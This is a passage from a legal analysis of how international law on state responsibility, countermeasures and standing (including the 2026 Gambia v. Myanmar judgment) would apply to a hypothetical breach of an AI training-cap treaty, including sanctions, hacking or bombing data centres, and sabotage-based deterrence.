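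Xue's objection raises a real problem, since a state may accept a treaty's obligations without expecting that any other party might sue over them. It is less persuasive when the parties have also agreed to let a court decide disputes about those obligations. Refusing The Gambia's case would have left the Convention's enforcement largely to states with an injury of their own, and there may be no such state when a government commits genocide against its own people.

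Lawyers still disagree about what to call a state in The Gambia's position, and the label matters because the remedies differ. Kress (2022), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, discusses whether such a state is really "non-injured", since a breach can cause a purely legal injury. Longobardo (2021), in *The Standing of Indirectly Injured States in the Litigation of Community Interests*, prefers "indirectly injured".

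### The November 2026 judgment

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide (Bajpai, *Standing Is Not Representation*, 2026). More important for State C, the Court then ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured, which it had never done before (Hofbauer and Janig, *Reparation for the Rohingya*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The International Law Commission admitted in 2001 that this part of Article 48 went somewhat beyond existing law. Almost no practice supported it, as Myanmar pointed out. Hofbauer and Janig find one arguable example, the Netherlands' submissions in an arbitration with Russia over the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise. The new judgment therefore puts State C in a much better position than it would have had a few weeks earlier.

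The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to allow the displaced Rohingya to return safely and to compensate them for the damage, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, an overview by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and on the amount and form of compensation, which the Court will decide in a later phase.

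The Court also took a new approach to guarantees of non-repetition. It had usually presumed that a state would not repeat conduct once a court had declared it unlawful. Here, it considered the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition, and did not mention the presumption. The signs of risk included Myanmar's continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and its persistent denial that any harm had occurred. If State A kept denying the ministry's order after the document leaked, State C could argue that the denial was itself a reason for guarantees. But the Court refused to order Myanmar to grant citizenship to all Rohingya because it thought that went too far. It might say the same if State C demanded that State A dismantle D's data centre.

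### Whether State C can claim State B's money

Unlike State C, which would be claiming for another state, The Gambia was claiming for people. In *'Settled by the Court'*, Botticelli (2026) points out that The Gambia's case had no injured state within the meaning of Article 42. The Court usually lets the parties negotiate compensation first and decides the amount only if they can't agree. This time it reserved that decision for itself, which Botticelli attributes to The Gambia's being able to litigate for the Rohingya but having no power to bargain away what Myanmar owes them.

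By the same reasoning, State C could ask a court to award State B $2 billion but could not accept $1 billion as a compromise. The answer is less clear if State B does not want the claim brought. Unlike the Rohingya, who cannot appear before the ICJ and need someone to act for them, State B can bring its own case. It may have decided that good relations with State A are worth more than the money. A court should probably require State B's consent before awarding it compensation at State C's request, but it should not require consent for cessation or guarantees, which also protect State C.

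The International Law Commission decided on 30 July 2026 to study obligations *erga omnes* and appointed Masahiko Asada as Special Rapporteur. Asada's *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, the syllabus that proposed the topic, distinguishes these obligations, which protect common interests, from peremptory norms, which protect fundamental values and which states cannot set aside. Every party could therefore be entitled to enforce a training cap even though the parties remained free to raise or repeal it.

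Oyarzábal mentions two questions that the syllabus leaves open, one of which is whether a state that is not directly injured may seek compensation on behalf of a state that is. The climate opinion accepts such a claim in principle, and the Myanmar judgment allows a similar one for a group of people, but the ICJ has not yet ordered a state to compensate an injured state at a third state's request.

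The other question is whether a state can still claim compensation after another state has invoked responsibility but asked only for cessation. Suppose State C sues first and asks the Court only to stop D's run. State B should still be able to claim its $2 billion, because Article 46 lets each injured state act separately and the Court's judgment binds only the parties to the case. The answer is less clear if State E then claims compensation on State B's behalf. State A could fairly object to defending the same conduct repeatedly, and Article 48 does not specify how many states may bring claims.

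Governments will elect the Commission's members in 2027, so those who finish the project may not be the ones who began it.

### Which obligations on AI would qualify

The cap in the example almost certainly protects a collective interest. In paragraph 440 of the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice reasoned that the obligations in the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change and the Paris Agreement are *erga omnes partes* because both treaties call climate change "a common concern of humankind" and seek to protect an essential interest of all states. Drafters of an AI treaty could use that phrase in their preamble, which would make it harder for State A to deny that the cap protects a collective interest.

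The phrase alone should not be enough, however. A treaty that divided a market for AI chips between two countries would not protect humanity merely because its first paragraph said it did. The Court also considered the purpose of the climate treaties, and it has said that some provisions of a treaty may create common-interest obligations while others do not. State A's promise to keep its developers below the cap would qualify, and so would its promise to inspect them, because the other parties depend on those inspections. A duty to pay the treaty secretariat's electricity bill on time probably would not qualify.

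Once the Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force, any party might also be able to demand compliance with it, even if the breach did not injure that party. A government that lets an AI system violate its own citizens' rights may injure no other state, so hardly any state could complain if only injured states were allowed to.

It is harder to determine which states may bring a claim under customary law. The ICJ held that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is owed to all states (*erga omnes*) because they share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. An AI model is not a shared resource of that kind. If D's model attacked only State B's banks, the dispute would look more like the Corfu Channel case, in which Britain complained about damage to its own ships.

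A model that could start a pandemic might be different, since every state would have an interest in preventing its release, and the argument from common interest would be at least as strong as it is for the climate. But State C would still have to show that a customary duty to prevent such harm exists, which is doubtful outside environmental law. The importance of the interest doesn't establish that duty, because Article 48 determines who may enforce an obligation and does not create one. Some existing obligations would apply without any new rule. For example, if a government had its developer build a system for use in a genocide, any party to the Genocide Convention could invoke that state's responsibility.

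### Notice, nationality and delay

State B must notify State A of its claim before pressing it (Article 43). State C must do the same if it relies on Article 48. The notice need not be in writing, but a short letter would avoid an argument later. State B can use the notice to specify how State A should end the breach and what form of reparation it wants. State B may generally choose compensation over restitution, but it cannot make that choice for other parties to whom State A still owes the obligation.

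Article 44 affects the parts of the claim that belong to State B's nationals. State B can normally claim only for its own people and companies, and Belgium lost Barcelona Traction under this rule. If one of the damaged banks were a foreign company with shareholders in State B, State B could not claim for the bank's losses. It is unclear how the rule would apply if State C sought compensation for State B's banks. The ICJ disregarded the victims' nationality in the Myanmar case, but the Genocide Convention protects people from their own governments, and a training cap has a different purpose.

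State B's banks may also have to try State A's courts before State B can claim on their behalf. The Commission requires them to use only remedies that are available and effective, so they could skip a lawsuit that was certain to fail under State A's law. The Commission's 2006 articles on states' claims for their nationals also make an exception for victims with no relevant connection to the responsible state. That would help a bank that had never done business in State A and knew D's model only as the source of the attack. State B can claim its government's own $200 million in repair costs without waiting for any lawsuit in State A.

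A state can lose its claim by waiving it or by accepting, through its conduct, that the claim has lapsed (Article 45). A waiver must be clear, but a careless demand can have a similar effect. In the Russian Indemnity case, Russia had repeatedly asked Turkey for the capital of a debt without mentioning interest, and Turkey paid it. The tribunal held that Russia had given up the interest. If State B asked only for the $2 billion for five years and State A then paid it, State B might likewise lose the $400 million in interest.

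International law sets no fixed deadline for bringing a claim. In 1903 an umpire allowed the Tagliaferro claim 31 years after the injury, because the claimant's government had given notice immediately. Whether a late claim is allowed depends mostly on whether the delay has harmed the other side, for instance because it could reasonably have thought the claim was over. In an AI case, delay could cause harm quickly, since developers routinely delete old checkpoints and logs. A government that learned of D's run through spying might want to say nothing for years to protect its source. It would do better to send a vague notice early, asking State A to preserve all records of large training runs.

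### A right to claim is not a right to a court

State C may have a strong claim under Article 48 but no court to bring it to, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent, however important the obligation is. In 1991 Portugal asked the Court to rule on a treaty that Australia had made with Indonesia over the sea off East Timor, which Indonesia was occupying. In 1995 the Court agreed that peoples have a right to self-determination and that the right is *erga omnes*. It still declined to decide the case, because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction.

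The ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has separate headings for the Court's jurisdiction to order reparation and a state's standing to request it. The Court had jurisdiction because Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets parties submit disputes about a state's responsibility, and Myanmar had accepted that article. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has none in force. A case against either country over a training run would therefore need a clause in the AI treaty giving the Court jurisdiction, or that country's consent to the particular case.

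The clause should expressly cover reparation and forbid reservations, by which a state excludes part of a treaty when joining it. Bangladesh's reservation to Article IX would have complicated any case it brought, but The Gambia had made no such reservation, and the Court allowed its case to proceed. State C could likewise sue over D's run even if State B had opted out of the court clause. If State A had opted out, however, no state could use the clause to sue it over the run.

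A court with jurisdiction could order a halt long before its final judgment. The Gambia filed its case against Myanmar on 11 November 2019, and 73 days later, on 23 January 2020, the ICJ ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence. If State C filed on day 30 of D's run and the Court moved at the same speed, the order could come on day 103, about 13 days before D reached the cap. State C would have to persuade the judges that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and the order would stop the run only if State A obeyed it. In its final judgment, the Court found that Myanmar had breached the order to preserve evidence.

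## Countermeasures by an injured state

If State A ignores the claims against it and no court can hear them, State B can put pressure on State A by breaking an obligation of its own, such as a promise to sell State A computer chips. That would normally be a second wrongful act, but Article 22 excuses it if it is a countermeasure, meaning that it responds to State A's earlier breach, uses no force and aims to make State A comply. According to the International Law Commission, the promise stays in force during the countermeasure, and State B is excused only while it meets the conditions for a countermeasure.

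Many of the Commission's members from developing countries feared that powerful states would use countermeasures to coerce weaker ones, which could do little in return. AI could make this imbalance worse. A country that makes most of the world's advanced chips can put pressure on almost any government, but a small country whose banks have lost $2 billion may have nothing that State A needs.

### Pressure that breaks no obligation

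State B should first check whether it needs to break an obligation. Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. *Countermeasures*, a compilation of the Commission's articles and commentary with later decisions, lists embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. State B could recall its ambassador, end joint research with D or refuse visas to D's engineers. It doesn't have to prove a breach, give notice or keep its response in proportion, so it could act on day 30 of D's run, when it has only a suspicion.

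Most export restrictions are retorsion, because a state usually has no duty to sell chips to another state. But a trade agreement can create that duty. WTO members have generally promised not to ban exports to one another, with exceptions, including one for essential security interests. State B's lawyers therefore need to read its treaties before classifying a refusal to ship chips. Calling the refusal a "sanction" doesn't help, because the word covers both lawful and unlawful measures.

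As a party specially affected by the breach, State B could also suspend all or part of the AI treaty between itself and State A under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The breach must be material, meaning that State A has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its object or purpose. A training run at four times the cap would almost certainly qualify, but a late report about a small run probably would not. The other parties could also agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty.

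Suspension under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention changes what State B owes, whereas a countermeasure only excuses State B for not performing an obligation it still has. Article 60 also applies only to the treaty that State A broke, so State B needs a countermeasure if it wants to stop performing a trade agreement because of a breach of the AI treaty. Countermeasures are available even for a minor breach. Suspension is also slower, because the Convention requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency. That delay matters because D's data centre can reach the cap in less than four months.

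### The conditions for a countermeasure

State B can take a countermeasure only if State A has actually committed a wrongful act that injured State B. Under Article 49, the measure must also aim to make State A perform the duties that follow from its breach, such as halting the run or paying for the damage. State B can continue countermeasures to obtain payment after the run has ended. Otherwise State A could avoid them by finishing the run quickly.

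State B cannot use a countermeasure as a punishment. If State A had stopped the breach and paid the full $2 billion, State B could hardly keep withholding chips because State A refused to apologise. The Commission considers a countermeasure highly unlikely to be proper in such a case.

A state may have to prove that its countermeasure was meant to induce compliance. Mexico taxed certain soft drinks and defended the tax as a response to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In 2007 a tribunal hearing a claim by two sweetener producers, Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, rejected this defence, finding that Mexico had not enacted the tax to make the United States comply. State B should therefore specify from the start what State A has to do for the measure to end.

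A countermeasure excuses State B's conduct only towards State A. During the First World War, Germany answered a British breach of the rules on contraband by adding goods to its own contraband list. It then sank the Cysne, a Portuguese ship carrying some of the added goods. In 1930 a tribunal held that Germany could not use Britain's breach to excuse harming Portugal. If State B stops selling chips to State A, a software company in State C may lose a customer, but this incidental loss gives it no legal complaint unless State B has also broken a promise to State C.

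Foreign investors may also have their own rights. In 2008 another tribunal decided a claim by Corn Products International over the same Mexican tax. It held that NAFTA gave investors rights separate from those of their governments, so an American breach could not excuse Mexico for violating them. If a similar investment treaty protected an office that D owned in State B, State B might be able to justify seizing the office as a countermeasure against State A but still owe D compensation.

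Article 49 also requires State B to choose reversible measures as far as possible. The Commission accepts that this rule is not absolute. For example, a state that withholds notice of a planned activity cannot usefully give notice once the activity is over. But if two lawful measures would be equally effective, State B should choose the one that lets it resume its obligation later, since irreparable damage to State A could look like punishment.

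Before acting, State B must call on State A to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate (Article 52). It can do all this in quick succession, and it needn't repeat a demand it has already made. State B may skip the notice and the offer if it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. For example, it might freeze State A's bank deposits before State A can move them abroad. The exception does not cover the call to comply, so State B should make that call as soon as it has a credible claim.

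State B must suspend its countermeasures once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. Going to court does not trigger this duty while D's run continues. After the run ends, State A could probably free its frozen deposits by accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction over the dispute, even if it had paid nothing. That seems a reasonable incentive, because State B could ask the Court for interim orders to protect its claim. If State A then refused to appear, or ignored an order to preserve D's training records, State B could resume its countermeasures.

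The court or tribunal must be able to deal with the case. An arbitration clause does not protect State A from countermeasures until someone has appointed the arbitrators, and a debate in the UN Security Council does not protect it either.

State B must end its countermeasures as soon as State A has complied (Article 53), but the states may disagree about whether it has. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body considered a similar disagreement over European restrictions on meat from hormone-treated animals, and read Article 53 as allowing countermeasures to continue until the responsible state has fully complied. If State A had paid $1.5 billion of the $2 billion, State B could therefore continue some countermeasures, though it would probably have to reduce them to fit the smaller debt.

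### How much pressure is proportionate

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The leading decisions are the Air Services arbitration, about an airline's flights, and the International Court of Justice's judgment in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, about the Danube. Neither the tribunal nor the Court simply compared the two sides' losses.

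The Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) arose from an aviation agreement between France and the United States. Pan American planned to fly passengers from the American west coast to Paris via London, where they would change to a smaller plane. France objected to the change of plane, and on 3 May 1978 it refused to let passengers disembark in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. On 9 May it began a procedure that led to an order prohibiting French airlines from flying between Paris and the west coast via Montreal. It never enforced the order, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement in July.

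The American order was harsher than the French measure. France had objected to the way Pan American was serving Paris, while the United States was going to stop the French flights altogether. The Arbitral Tribunal nevertheless found that the response did not appear "clearly disproportionate". Besides the airlines' losses, it considered the importance of the principle, since the United States had made similar agreements with many other countries. It admitted that it could judge proportionality only approximately. One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts that the response was proportionate.

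The arbitrators rejected the argument that a state may not take countermeasures during negotiations. They warned that retaliation can provoke more retaliation and described a countermeasure as "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". The United States had helped its case by pressing for arbitration from the beginning.

Czechoslovakia went too far in its response to Hungary in the Danube case. The two states had agreed in 1977 to build and operate a joint system of dams. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work, although Czechoslovakia had invested heavily in the project and repeatedly asked Hungary to resume. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory and diverted between 80 and 90 percent of the water, mainly for its own benefit.

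The ICJ accepted that Czechoslovakia was responding to a real breach, had directed its measure at Hungary and had first called on Hungary to comply. But the Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its equitable and reasonable share of a river that belonged to both countries. Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a joint project. The Court did not need to decide whether Czechoslovakia could have reversed the measure.

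State B can argue from *Air Services* that D's run endangered the whole system of limits on training, so its response may exceed the $2 billion its victims lost. The Danube case limits this argument. If State B controlled a river that supplied State A's cities, it could not cut off the water in response to the run, even if the lost water was worth less than $2 billion.

The Commission deliberately worded Article 51 as a positive requirement because it worried that an earlier draft, which said only that countermeasures must not be out of proportion, would give states too much latitude. A clearly excessive measure can also suggest that State B's real aim was to punish State A, in which case the measure would breach Article 49 as well.

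### Obligations that countermeasures cannot affect

However serious State A's breach was, Article 50 bars State B from threatening or using force, violating fundamental human rights, taking reprisals that humanitarian law prohibits or breaching any other peremptory norm.

In 2000 Suriname's navy ordered an oil rig working under a licence from Guyana to leave disputed waters or face the consequences. Suriname argued that the order was a countermeasure against a wrongful act by Guyana. In 2007 a tribunal rejected that argument, holding that the order was an unlawful threat of force and that countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force.

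Human rights protections also limit economic pressure. In 1997 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights distinguished between putting pressure on a country's governing elite and making its most vulnerable people suffer. State B could justify cutting off chip supplies to State A's military laboratories much more easily than disabling the computers that run its hospitals.

State B must respect the inviolability of State A's diplomats, their embassy and its archives. It may expel a diplomat, but expulsion is already lawful and does not need to be justified as a countermeasure. State B also cannot suspend an agreed procedure for settling the dispute. If the AI treaty gives the ICJ jurisdiction, State B cannot withdraw from that clause as a countermeasure to avoid a ruling on its own conduct.

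### Five responses to D's training run

State B might consider withholding chips, freezing assets, exceeding the cap itself, disrupting D's data centre or bombing it. Assuming that State B has first called on State A to comply, the likely results are:

| Response | Version 1 (State A ordered the run) | Version 2 (State A failed to prevent it) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips it has promised to sell | Probably lawful | Probably lawful on a smaller scale |
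| Freezing State A's assets | Probably lawful up to about $2 billion | Doubtful if State A may owe no compensation |
| Suspending its own training cap | Not lawful as a countermeasure | Not lawful as a countermeasure |
| Disrupting the data centre by computer | Possibly lawful if limited and reversible | Harder to justify |
| Bombing the data centre | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Withholding the chips is the safest option. Suppose a trade agreement requires State B to let State A buy 20,000 chips a month. At $2 an hour for each chip, delaying one month's shipment by 30 days would cost State A about $29 million in lost computing, which is small compared with a $2 billion loss. The delay would also make another large training run harder, and State B could deliver the chips once State A complied. If both states belong to the WTO and the measure would breach WTO rules, State B might have to use WTO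 procedures before retaliating over a trade violation. Those procedures may not help it with a breach of an AI treaty.

Freezing State A's deposits fits the claim for money more closely. The freeze might breach several obligations at once, including the obligation to respect State A's immunity, but proportionality is still judged for the measure as a whole. State B should not freeze the accounts that fund State A's embassy. A freeze is also possible only if State A has assets within State B's reach. After Albania failed to pay the damages it owed in the Corfu Channel case, the British government was apparently ready to confiscate Albanian assets in the United Kingdom but could not find any.

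Confiscating the frozen money would be harder to justify than keeping it frozen. Lawyers have argued about this since Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Supporters of confiscation say that giving the money to Ukraine would reduce Russia's debt for war damage by the same amount, leaving Russia no worse off. Critics reply that a transfer is permanent, so Russia could no longer get the money back by complying and would lose that reason to comply. The critics have the better argument in State B's case, at least until a court or an agreement has fixed the debt, because State B would be deciding its own claim and collecting on it if it took the $500 million before then.

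State B's most obvious response would be to exceed the cap, and the Commission thinks a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it suspends the same obligation or a closely related one. But State B also promised State C that it would stay below the cap, so a training run that exceeded it would wrong an innocent state, as Germany did when it sank the Cysne. State B could delete the resulting model later, but its engineers would keep what they had learned.

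Article 60 has the same difficulty if State B relies on being specially affected, because State B can then suspend the treaty only between itself and State A. State B could lawfully start a larger run only if the breach radically changed every party's position, which would let it suspend the cap towards all the other parties.

### Hacking or bombing the data centre

Suppose that on day 200 of D's run, State B's intelligence service locks D's engineers out of the software that assigns work to the chips. It offers to restore access as soon as State A orders D to halt the run. The model has not harmed anyone yet, so State B would first have to qualify as injured, perhaps because the cap works like a disarmament treaty. If it does, it has a fairly good case. The lockout would cost D about $4.8 million a day in idle chips, but it would stop only a computation that State A already has a duty to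 stop, and State B could reverse it.

Other kinds of sabotage would be much harder to defend. If State B switched off the cooling system and ruined all 100,000 chips, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. That damage would be irreversible and might amount to a use of force. The malware might spread to computers in State C, or the data centre might also be storing a hospital's records.

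State B might prefer to delete the model on its own, arguing that State A owes it deletion anyway. Slovakia, which inherited the Danube dispute when Czechoslovakia broke up, made similar arguments to the ICJ. It described Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river as the closest available substitute for the joint project and as a way of limiting Czechoslovakia's losses. The Court held that neither argument could excuse the diversion. A duty to limit losses may affect how much compensation a state receives, but it does not make an otherwise wrongful act lawful. State B may block the model's attacks on its own networks, because doing so breaks no obligation to State A.

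States disagree about which hacking needs a legal justification. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to another country's computer infrastructure violates international law, whatever its effects. On that view, even entering D's network to look around would have to qualify as a valid countermeasure by State B. Other states would require some harmful effect before treating the access as a violation.

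States also disagree about when hacking becomes a use of force, which cannot be justified as a countermeasure. As Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* explains, states generally agree that a cyber operation is a use of force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack, such as causing a train crash. Some would include an operation that stops computers from working without damaging them. By that test, even locking D's engineers out could be a use of force. More than 100 states have published views on how international law applies to cyber operations, but after objections, UN negotiators removed a sentence clarifying the threshold, according to an opinion article in The National (2026).

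An air strike is a use of force, so State B could not justify it as a countermeasure, only as self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. D's training run was not an armed attack, and the later attack on State B's banks probably wasn't one either, since The National treats ransomware against banks as unlawful but not as force.

State B would have a more serious argument for bombing the data centre where D trained its model if the model had opened a dam above a town. It would still have to show that State A was responsible for the attack, since the ministry had ordered only the training, and that bombing was necessary and proportionate. Destroying the data centre might not stop the attack if copies of the model were running in three other countries.

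### Threatening sabotage before any breach

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, which would not require states to wait for a breach. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that begins with spying on developers. States could then secretly degrade a rival's training run, launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb them or threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They recommend building data centres away from cities, using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and improving cyber weapons so that states can avoid bombing.

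The largest legal problem is what triggers an attack. Under the proposal, a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, but a countermeasure requires an actual breach. Without a treaty that limits training, State A may break no rule by building a model that frightens State B. Even under the example treaty, D's run has reached only about 86 percent of the cap on day 100, so sabotage on that day could not be a response to a breach of the cap. Hungary made a similar mistake in the Danube case when it terminated the dam treaty in May 1992, about five months before Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The ICJ held that the termination was premature.

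Threats against data centres can be unlawful even if nobody carries them out. If State B announced that it would bomb any site where D trained a larger model, it would be threatening force, as Suriname did. The problem with secret sabotage is that if State A thinks a software fault ruined D's run, it has no reason to comply, and State B has not told it what it must do. State A could easily make that mistake because training runs are unpredictable and often fail for ordinary reasons, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in attacks that leave few signs of intrusion.

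Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen are more permissive of covert operations in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. In their view, China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force. In most cases it is not unlawful intervention in American affairs either, so it would not justify countermeasures. But they conclude that some carefully limited data poisoning might break no rule, and so would need no such justification. The poisoning could still be coercive intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's choices.

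If Corn and Jensen are right, some of the lower steps on the ladder could be lawful even before a breach. France and the African Union would presumably reject that view for any operation that began with unauthorised access. A state that relied on the more permissive view would have trouble complaining if a rival poisoned its own developers' data.

Preventive sabotage is not a countermeasure, so a government that used it would have to find another legal excuse or accept that it was breaking the law. Supporters of MAIM could reply that no government will let a rival build a superintelligence merely because the rival has not broken a treaty yet, and they may well be right. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that states will not keep treaties on AI without the threat of force. This is a serious objection to relying on legal remedies alone, but it doesn't change what counts as a countermeasure.

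*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a version of the proposal in which states also retaliate against AI development that violates a norm, but warns that countries could still build dangerous AI despite such threats. If the norm were a clear cap in a binding treaty, this part of the proposal would be closer to the law on countermeasures, because states could at least be retaliating against a breach that other states can check.

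State B also has lawful ways to act earlier. It can stop voluntary chip sales as soon as it becomes suspicious. If State A turns inspectors away on day 50, it breaches its promise to allow inspections, and State B may be able to take proportionate countermeasures more than two months before D reaches the cap. A duty to declare large runs before they start would give State B an even earlier opportunity. Negotiators who want to prevent sabotage should therefore include duties that a state would have to break well before its developer had a dangerous model.

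### If State B is wrong about the ministry

State B takes countermeasures at its own risk. An honest mistake about whether there was a breach does not excuse it, even if the evidence looked convincing at the time. The *Air Services* award refers to a situation that breaches an obligation "in one State's view", but the Commission rejects the reading that an honest belief is enough, because the United States was in fact responding to a French breach.

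Germany's dispute with Portugal over Naulilaa shows how such a mistake can happen. In October 1914, after a misunderstanding at the Portuguese post of Naulilaa, in Angola, Portuguese soldiers killed a German official and two officers. German forces then attacked several Portuguese posts. In 1928 a tribunal held that Portugal had committed no wrongful act that could justify reprisals. Germany had also made no prior demand, and its response was excessive.

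Suppose State B freezes $2 billion because a leaked document appears to show that State A's ministry ordered D's run, but the document is forged. If State A's regulator inspected D properly and D deceived it, State A committed no breach, and the freeze was unlawful from the first day. If the freeze lasted a year, State A would lose $80 million in interest at 4 percent, and State B would have to repay it.

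If the regulator had ignored the warnings, State A would still have breached its promise to inspect, even though the forged document would no longer support State B's claim. The freeze could then be lawful if it was proportionate to that breach. State B should therefore mention the regulator's failure in its first demand, even if it firmly believes that the ministry gave an order.

A countermeasure that is proportionate to a deliberate breach may be excessive for a careless one. Under Article 51, proportionality depends first on the injury. If a proper inspection would almost certainly have stopped D, the regulator's failure cost State B nearly the full $2 billion. If D would probably have completed the run anyway, State B's injury from that failure is much smaller. Carelessness is also less serious than an order to exceed the cap, though a regulator that ignored six warnings committed a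 worse breach than one that misread a single report.

The purpose of the measure also changes. If the ministry ordered the run, State B can press for the full $2 billion. If State A only failed to prevent it, a court might award all, part or none of that sum, so State B would take a considerable risk by freezing $2 billion. It would be safer to delay chip shipments until State A's regulator starts inspecting large data centres, as State A is clearly obliged to do. Once the inspections begin, State B could justify further delay only by its claim for compensation.

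Hacking D's data centre would also be harder to defend in version 2, because it might stop D without doing anything to make State A supervise its developers. State B could argue that the disruption puts pressure on State A to inspect, but withholding chips would apply that pressure with less danger to other people.

To reduce the risk of a mistake, State B should begin with a measure that would be proportionate even if the ministry had given no order. It could add stronger measures if better evidence appeared. If State B acts unlawfully, State A becomes an injured state and may take countermeasures of its own. Without a court to decide who is right, each government could believe it is enforcing the law against the other.

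## Whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures

State C may want to pressure State A, particularly if State B is too weak to do so. If the cap works like a disarmament treaty, State C is also injured and may take countermeasures on the same terms as State B. Otherwise, State C can demand that State A halt the run and pay State B, but lawyers disagree about whether it may take countermeasures to enforce that demand.

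A countermeasure by a state that is not injured is called a third-party countermeasure, or a collective countermeasure when several states act together. The disagreement over whether such states may take countermeasures does not affect retorsion, such as stopping voluntary chip sales. The disagreement does matter if State C has promised to sell State A the chips.

### Why the Commission left the question open

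The Commission's 2000 draft would have let uninjured states take countermeasures in two situations. They could act at the request and on behalf of an injured state, but only to the extent that state could have acted itself. They could also act without a request if the breach was serious and the responsible state owed the obligation to the international community as a whole.

*All's Well That Ends Well* (Tams 2002) quotes Japan's objection that the second rule was "innovative" or "revolutionary", and *Third-party countermeasures* (Dawidowicz) collects many other objections. Cuba said that economic pressure was as much a form of aggression as military force. Botswana feared that powerful states would use the rule against weaker ones they disliked for other reasons. The United Kingdom warned that the rule could destabilise treaty relations, and the United States preferred to leave the most serious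 breaches to the Security Council. But some small states wanted the rule, and Mongolia regretted its deletion for that reason.

The United Kingdom proposed a saving clause, which would leave the issue open. James Crawford, the International Law Commission's last Special Rapporteur on state responsibility, put forward a similar compromise so that the dispute would not endanger the rest of the Articles. This became Article 54, which preserves an uninjured state's right to take "lawful measures" to obtain cessation of the breach and reparation for the victims. The Commission explains that it avoided the word "countermeasures" so as not to prejudice either position.

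State C may therefore take lawful measures, but Article 54 leaves open whether withholding promised chips is one. Tams thinks the Commission might as well have left the provision out. According to a United Nations press release, Japan was pleased with the change and noted that the new clause did not exclude a future role for uninjured states.

The Commission found "no clearly recognized entitlement" to take countermeasures in the collective interest, but this finding does not prohibit them. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for State C than for State A, because State C would be breaking its promise to sell chips and would have to establish an excuse.

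### The case for allowing them

If State B alone may take countermeasures, State A runs little risk as long as its models harm only weak countries. Before D's model has harmed anyone, perhaps no state could take countermeasures, even if the run has passed the cap. State C could demand a halt under Article 48, but without a court it would have to rely on State A's goodwill.

Crawford also argued that states with no peaceful way to enforce fundamental obligations would come under more pressure to intervene by force. This seems a good argument for AI too. Some writers already propose sabotaging data centres, and a coalition has less reason to bomb them if it can lawfully cut off the supply of chips.

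The Security Council often takes no enforcement action in response to serious breaches. Dawidowicz lists Cambodia, Rwanda and Zimbabwe among the examples. The Council would be even less likely to act against the United States or China, which both have a veto.

### The case against

A state that takes countermeasures decides for itself whether there has been a breach, and the more states are allowed to do so, the more often one of them will be mistaken or dishonest. Weaker countries have reason to worry about this. In 1850 Britain blockaded the port of Piraeus because Greece would not compensate a British subject for damage done by a mob.

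Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, an earlier Special Rapporteur, proposed a safeguard under which the General Assembly or the Security Council would first consider the alleged breach and the ICJ would then rule on it. Governments and other members of the Commission rejected the plan, partly because a serious breach would probably be over before the Court ruled. D's run would probably also be over by then.

In 2005 the Institut de Droit International, a private body of international lawyers, suggested a simpler test. Uninjured states could take countermeasures only if the international community widely acknowledged the breach. Dawidowicz does not think the law requires this, but finds that states usually issue joint statements before they act and that their past measures generally responded to real and serious breaches. That record is somewhat reassuring, but most of those breaches were invasions, massacres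 or repression, which many people witnessed. The evidence of an unlawful training run might be power readings and an intelligence report that its owner will not share.

Several governments argued that third-party countermeasures would encroach on the Security Council's powers. Dawidowicz replies that the two can coexist, because the Council's task is to keep the peace while countermeasures enforce legal obligations. States took such measures against Argentina, Iraq and Sudan while the Council was dealing with the same crises. This is a fairly good answer to the claim that the UN Charter forbids them, but a weaker one to Cameroon's worry that states already inclined to act without the Council would marginalise it further.

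Enforcement has also been selective, and governments have been inconsistent about the principle. Tanzania told the General Assembly's legal committee that countermeasures threatened small and weak states, but according to Dawidowicz, it had itself taken third-party countermeasures against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe. The United States and the United Kingdom also opposed the rule, although they had earlier acted in much the way it would have allowed.

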